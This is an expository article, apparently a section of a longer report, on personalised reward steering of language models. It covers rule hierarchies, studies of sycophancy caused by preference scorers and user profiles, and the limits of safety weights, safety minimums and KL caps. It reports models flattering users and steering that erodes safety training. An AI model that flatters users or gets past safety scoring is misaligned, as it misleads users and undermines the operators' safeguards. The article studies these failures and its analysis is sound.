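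Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one. The law comes first and rules out content such as incitement to genocide. Each company or developer community then adds its own limits, for example on political extremism. Users can adjust whatever remains, such as reading level and style. The proposal specifies who sets the rules at each tier but leaves open what many of those rules should be. Style preferences are also not always harmless, since the formality dial described earlier reduced a medical explanation to a single question.

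### What developers let users change

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that belong to the second tier. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. The company's fixed rules override instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions override users'. Defaults, such as tone and format, rank lowest, and users can change them by asking.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits for its model Claude, businesses can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust what the businesses leave open, for example by asking for blunt feedback. The constitution calls for more caution about requests to loosen a default than about requests to tighten one. Both documents tell the model to avoid sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't.

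These rules shape how a model responds to written instructions. A scorer changes the model's probabilities after the model has computed them, so the model can't refuse the change as it could refuse a request. Steering can therefore weaken the base model's safety training even if nobody intends it, as happened when Huang and colleagues' helpfulness scorer made harmful replies more common.

### How approval can reward agreement

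Most personal scorers learn from the answers a user picks, which show what the user approves of but not whether it is accurate. If a user picks the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 80% of the time, the scorer gives agreement a reward of 1.39. Suppose the user then states a false belief that the base model would correct 90% of the time. Steering with this reward lowers the correction rate to 69% at β = 1 and to 12% at β = 3. The scorer learns to reward agreement in general, even though each of the user's choices may have been reasonable because the user may have been right on those occasions.

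In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues looked for this pattern in three public collections of human choices. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the main source of PAD's training data, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25%, and the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%.

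The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the common view that human feedback broadly teaches models to flatter. One exception was when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, though people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. These are averages over many people, and a scorer fitted to one person could learn a much stronger preference for agreement.

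Labels from language models can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 values chosen as likely to favour agreement. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that avoid correcting the user, even on facts. Llama 3.2 3B agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when trained on such grades, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The increase was small but appeared for all 20 values. With randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement rose for some and fell for others.

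### Measurements with scorers, prompts and memory

Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, fine-tuned it on one user's choices, and tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. When the simulated users disagreed strongly, accuracy on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. Accuracy stayed about the same when the choices were between Reddit summaries, on which people mostly agreed.

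The test had the scorers judge finished answers, so it doesn't show how much harm they would do when steering text generation. The loss may also depend on the type of scorer. Fine-tuning can erase what a reward model learned about safety. Fitting a few preference weights leaves the shared features intact, but the user's weights can still cancel or reverse a safety feature's effect on the score.

The other measurements concern prompts and memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to draw inappropriate agreement with a particular invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

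*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) draws on two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. The researchers asked models for advice on personal disputes and measured how often the advice found no fault with the person asking. Adding a memory profile of the student raised this measure by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect is not inevitable.

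Profiles can also narrow advice and reduce accuracy. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5.4 included 87% of the suggestions judged useful for a user when it had no profile, and 34% when it had one. Profiles lowered accuracy on factual and reasoning benchmarks by up to 4.3%.

Asking the model to consider first whether it needed the user's information helped only partly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding irrelevant personal details rose from 21.5 to 81.0 out of 100. Its score for resisting sycophancy rose from 0.4 to 21.0, still far below the 55.1 it had without any personal information. Mentions of the user therefore seem easier to remove than a tendency to agree with the user.

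The effect of personalisation also depends on the model's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personalisation made nine models more emotionally validating. Models with personal information challenged users' assumptions more when acting as advisers, but gave up their own positions more readily when acting as social peers.

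None of these studies measured sycophancy in text steered by a personal scorer, and their results for prompts may not apply to it. A profile can reveal which opinion would please the user. A list of style weights usually doesn't, but a positive weight on agreement would favour text that agrees with any opinion the user states during the conversation.

### A shared safety scorer with a fixed weight

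Cai and colleagues suggest combining a personal reward with a shared safety model. In the simplest version, the operator adds a safety score $s$ to the user's reward $r_u$, with a weight $c$ that the user can't change:

$$r(x,y) = r_u(x,y) + c\,s(x,y)$$

Suppose both scores lie between 0 and 1. If the operator steers whole answers exactly, steering can multiply the odds of an answer with a safety score of 0 against one with a score of 1 by at most $e^{\beta(1-c)}$. If $c$ is 1 or more, steering can't raise those odds, whatever the user prefers. If $c = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, it can raise them by a factor of about 12.

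The guarantee fails if the user's reward has no upper limit, because a strong enough preference then outweighs any fixed weight. It is also weaker for borderline content, since an answer with a safety score of 0.8 loses only $0.2c$. If the safety scorer misses a kind of harm, the weight does not penalise it. A very high weight is not a complete solution either, because it may favour refusing harmless requests.

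### A minimum level of safety

An operator can instead set a safety minimum with SITAlign, the method from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, which adjusts a reward's weight to keep that reward's expected value above a threshold. With helpfulness as the goal and a minimum for harmlessness, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the baseline's. It rated SITAlign's answers at least as helpful 22.3% more often than it did MOD's.

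A minimum harmlessness score constrains only the average answer, and its protection also depends on how well the score tracks harm. In a test of the scorer, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers scoring above a threshold of −12 to be harmless and the rest harmful.

SITAlign also only approximates the weight it needs, because calculating it exactly at every token would be too slow. Suppose the candidate tokens have safety values of 0 or 1, averaging 0.90, and the average must reach at least 0.99. If the other reward is neutral, this requires a weight of 2.4. A quadratic approximation of the kind SITAlign uses gives a weight of 1.0, which raises the average only to 0.96. If none of the candidates is safe, no weight can help, and the software must do something else, such as refuse.

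Cai and colleagues mention a stricter option, which is to filter finished answers and reject any whose safety score is too low. Every answer that reaches the user then meets the minimum score, although that score may be wrong. The user has to wait for the check, and the base model may need several attempts.

### A cap on KL divergence

A cap on KL divergence limits how far steering can move the model in any direction, so it doesn't require a safety scorer. Suppose that the base model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt with probability $p = 0.001$. If the divergence on that prompt is at most $K$, the steered model's probability $q$ of a harmful answer must satisfy

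$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le K$$

| Cap on KL divergence | Highest possible probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 53% |

These are worst cases, in which steering uses all the divergence to produce harm. Most preferences would not do this, but a user who wanted the harmful answer would steer the model towards it. The cap would have to be very low to prevent this, and would then also block harmless personalisation. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, even the method that diverged less had divergences of 2.7 to 8.7. A cap also wouldn't remove any flattery that the base model already produces.

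*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* proves a bound on SITAlign's divergence, but the bound grows with the length of the answer. For a 128-token answer, with the steering strengths and the maximum reward all equal to 1, the bound is at least 129, so it rules out almost nothing.

Limiting the range of the reward, as Wang and colleagues do to reduce over-optimisation, gives a firmer guarantee. If the steering strength times the range is 3, exact steering of whole answers can raise the harmful answer's probability from 0.1% to at most 2%. Approximate steering of single tokens can exceed this limit because its errors accumulate.

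### A student project on toxicity preferences

Some preferences need only a one-way control. Coroi (2026), in *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, let users be stricter than the base model but never laxer. A classifier rates each candidate token's effect on six categories, such as insults, profanity and threats. The software then changes the candidate's log probability, before rescaling, to

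$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid s) - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{6} w_{u,j}\,T_j(s \oplus a)$$

where $T_j$ is the toxicity in category $j$, $w_{u,j}$ is the user's sensitivity to it and α sets the strength. The weights can't be negative, so the penalty only ever favours text that the classifier rates as less toxic.

Coroi estimated users' sensitivities from their PRISM ratings and used them to steer Llama 3.1 8B. Three versions of the method brought toxicity scores 15% to 21% closer to those of answers the same users had accepted. The scores were already tiny, and the best version reduced the average error from 0.011 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 137 cases with higher toxicity, the reductions were nearly aligned with the user's weights, with a median cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 is a perfect match). With another user's weights, the similarity was 0.77, so only a small part of the match was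 specific to the user.

The penalty can also remove information. One user, especially sensitive to attacks on identity, asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion. In the passages Coroi quotes, the unsteered answer mentions historical wars and the misuse of Islamic teachings to justify terrorism, while the steered answer mentions only peace, compassion and similar values. Toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text about identity, so a limit meant to prevent abuse can narrow an answer on a contested subject.

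In a companion thesis, *Personalized Pre-Decoding Alignment for Training-Free Toxicity Reduction*, Florea (2026) tried to serve similar preferences through prompts. In one method, a second language model rewrote the user's message. It turned a statement against gay marriage into one in favour, instead of asking for a civil discussion of the user's position.

### What a stored preference vector reveals

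A preference vector is a short list of numbers that can reveal sensitive information about the user. A high weight on identity attacks might suggest that the user belongs to a group that people often attack, and Coroi did not release the individual vectors. Weights fitted to choices about controversial subjects may reflect the user's politics or religion. Ordinary conversations can reveal these too. In Jain and colleagues' study, 71% of participants said that GPT 4.1 Mini had inferred their political views at least somewhat accurately from their chats.

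The sensitivity weights can also be misleading. Coroi calculated each weight as the average toxicity of the answers a user had rated, with disliked answers counting for more. Someone who had seen a lot of toxic text could therefore get high weights even if they weren't unusually sensitive. One version of the method even treated a high average weight as a sign of tolerance and switched the protection off. Kirk and colleagues warn about this kind of profiling, in which a system categorises people without their consent.

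A user's vector of weights may also identify them. Six weights with ten possible levels each allow a million combinations, so two services that used the same features might be able to link a user's accounts. Weights fitted to 15 choices are probably too noisy for this, but more data would make both the personalisation and the link more reliable. Cai and colleagues recommend anonymising data, storing less of it and keeping it for a shorter time, but removing the user's name would not be enough if the vector were distinctive.

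When preferences are stored separately rather than trained into the language model, an operator can show users their preference weights, let them correct mistakes and delete the weights on request. Steering then stops immediately, and the base model behaves as it did before. The operator can also fix an unwanted weight, such as one that favours agreeing with the user, at zero for everyone.

This control works best when the features have clear meanings. Learned features may mix agreement with warmth, so removing one could weaken the other. Deleting the vector doesn't delete the choices the operator used to calculate it. If the operator has already used those choices to train the shared features, some of their influence will remain until the next retraining, even if the operator deletes the choices too.
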